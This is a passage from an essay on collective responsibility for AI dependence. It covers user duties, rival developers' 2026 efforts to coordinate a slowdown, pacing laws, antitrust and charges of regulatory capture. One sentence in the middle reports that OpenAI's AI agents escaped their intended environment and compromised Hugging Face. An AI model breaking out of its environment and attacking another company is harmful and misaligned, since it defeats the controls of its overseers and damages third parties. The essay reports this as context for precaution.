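A more worrying objection is that talk of users' responsibility helps companies avoid blame. In the mid-2000s, the oil company BP invited the public to calculate their personal carbon footprints, which critics saw as a way to shift attention from oil producers to their customers. A developer could similarly publish tips to help doctors keep their skills while removing the practice mode from its software. If the doctors then lost their skills, the developer could blame them for ignoring the tips.

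Young's model doesn't support this, because it gives more responsibility to those with more power. O'Neill similarly gives greater obligations to those who can do more about other people's vulnerability. But a company could easily quote the claim that everyone is responsible and leave out the greater responsibility of the powerful.

Making the developer act often takes less work overall than leaving a task to users. Suppose two million users each need ten minutes to copy their records out of an AI system by hand. Together they would spend over 330,000 hours, while the developer could build an export button in 500 hours. Users shouldn't have to do the copying, though they might reasonably join a campaign for the button.

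One way to test a duty placed on users is to ask whether it would remain if the developer, the hospital and the ministry had all done their part. Doctors would still need to practise and report errors, because nobody else can do those things for them, but they would not need to copy records by hand. The objection is therefore sound against duties that make up for a company's neglect but weak against organising, which can move burdens back to the company.

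### Developers that want to slow down together

Rival developers are a much smaller group than users, and in 2026 some of them began trying to make joint action possible. In a July open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of leading AI companies said that every company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their employers' position in similar terms. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

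Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatories and emphasises that they wanted to prepare for future coordination, not to slow development immediately. This is close to what Collins thinks members of an unorganised group should do, because no single employee can slow the industry, but each can help create a way for it to decide whether to slow down.

A company can show some restraint even if its rivals don't. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its development of advanced models after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company. Competition therefore doesn't excuse a developer from every precaution, though OpenAI's pause did not oblige any rival to stop.

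In November, Anthropic's chief executive called for a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, and giving government the power to block risky training (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Such a law would avoid much of the problem of forming a group, because a legislature can already make decisions.

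On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree among themselves to limit how intelligent their systems may become and to require safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than give up human control of the future.

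Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published the company's figures on the measure OpenAI had suggested and offered to collaborate, though he argued that developers could easily game the measure. The two companies were at least signalling that they were willing to coordinate, but still had no procedure that could bind either of them.

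Felstead (2026) warns in Lawfare that antitrust rules, which stop rivals from colluding against their customers, might prevent developers from agreeing to pause. If so, developers that think a pause is necessary should ask the government for a lawful way to arrange one, and can't use the law as a reason for doing nothing.

### Pace and dependence

These proposals mostly concern how fast AI improves, not how far people come to depend on it. Four waits of 90 days would delay development by almost a year, but a doctor needs three years to learn to read scans. Even if AI stopped improving, the forty hospitals could still close their training course and rely on the system they already had. Slower progress would mainly help by giving researchers more time to measure the loss of skill before AI spread further.

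Dependence could also make pacing harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. A customer with a good alternative can tolerate such a suspension, but a government would hesitate to order one if hospitals had no other way to read scans.

OpenAI's proposal also depends on people's skills, since it would limit AI's intelligence relative to people's. If doctors forget how to read scans, AI gets further ahead of them even if it doesn't improve.

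Developers could start with a small agreement about dependence. One could promise to keep a practice mode and publish how often doctors change its system's readings, provided its two main rivals did the same. None of them would then risk looking worse than a competitor that hid its figures. Because the promise wouldn't fix prices or hold back products, it would probably raise fewer antitrust problems than a pause, though the developers' lawyers would have to check. If the rivals refused, the developer could ask a regulator to set a minimum standard for all of them.

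### The charge of regulatory capture

Proposals from the leading companies make many people suspicious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says the plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

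The suspicion extends beyond opponents of regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

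A company can gain from a rule that also benefits everyone else, so its interest in a proposal doesn't show that the proposal is bad. A pause could even help smaller rivals catch up with the leaders. Critics make a better case when they point to a particular provision, such as a test that only the largest developers can afford or a panel of judges that the developers choose.

Developers have a duty to ask for rules, but the danger of regulatory capture is still a good reason not to let them write those rules. They know the most about their systems, so they should supply evidence and say what rules they would accept. Legislators should also hear from people who don't sell AI, including doctors who have watched their colleagues stop checking its output. An association of users can give legislators this evidence more easily than a million separate patients could.

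A developer that seriously offers to cooperate with its rivals and gets no answer is like Schmid's passenger, and isn't to blame for the failure to act together. It must still give its own customers proper notice before withdrawing a model, because it can do that without anyone's agreement.
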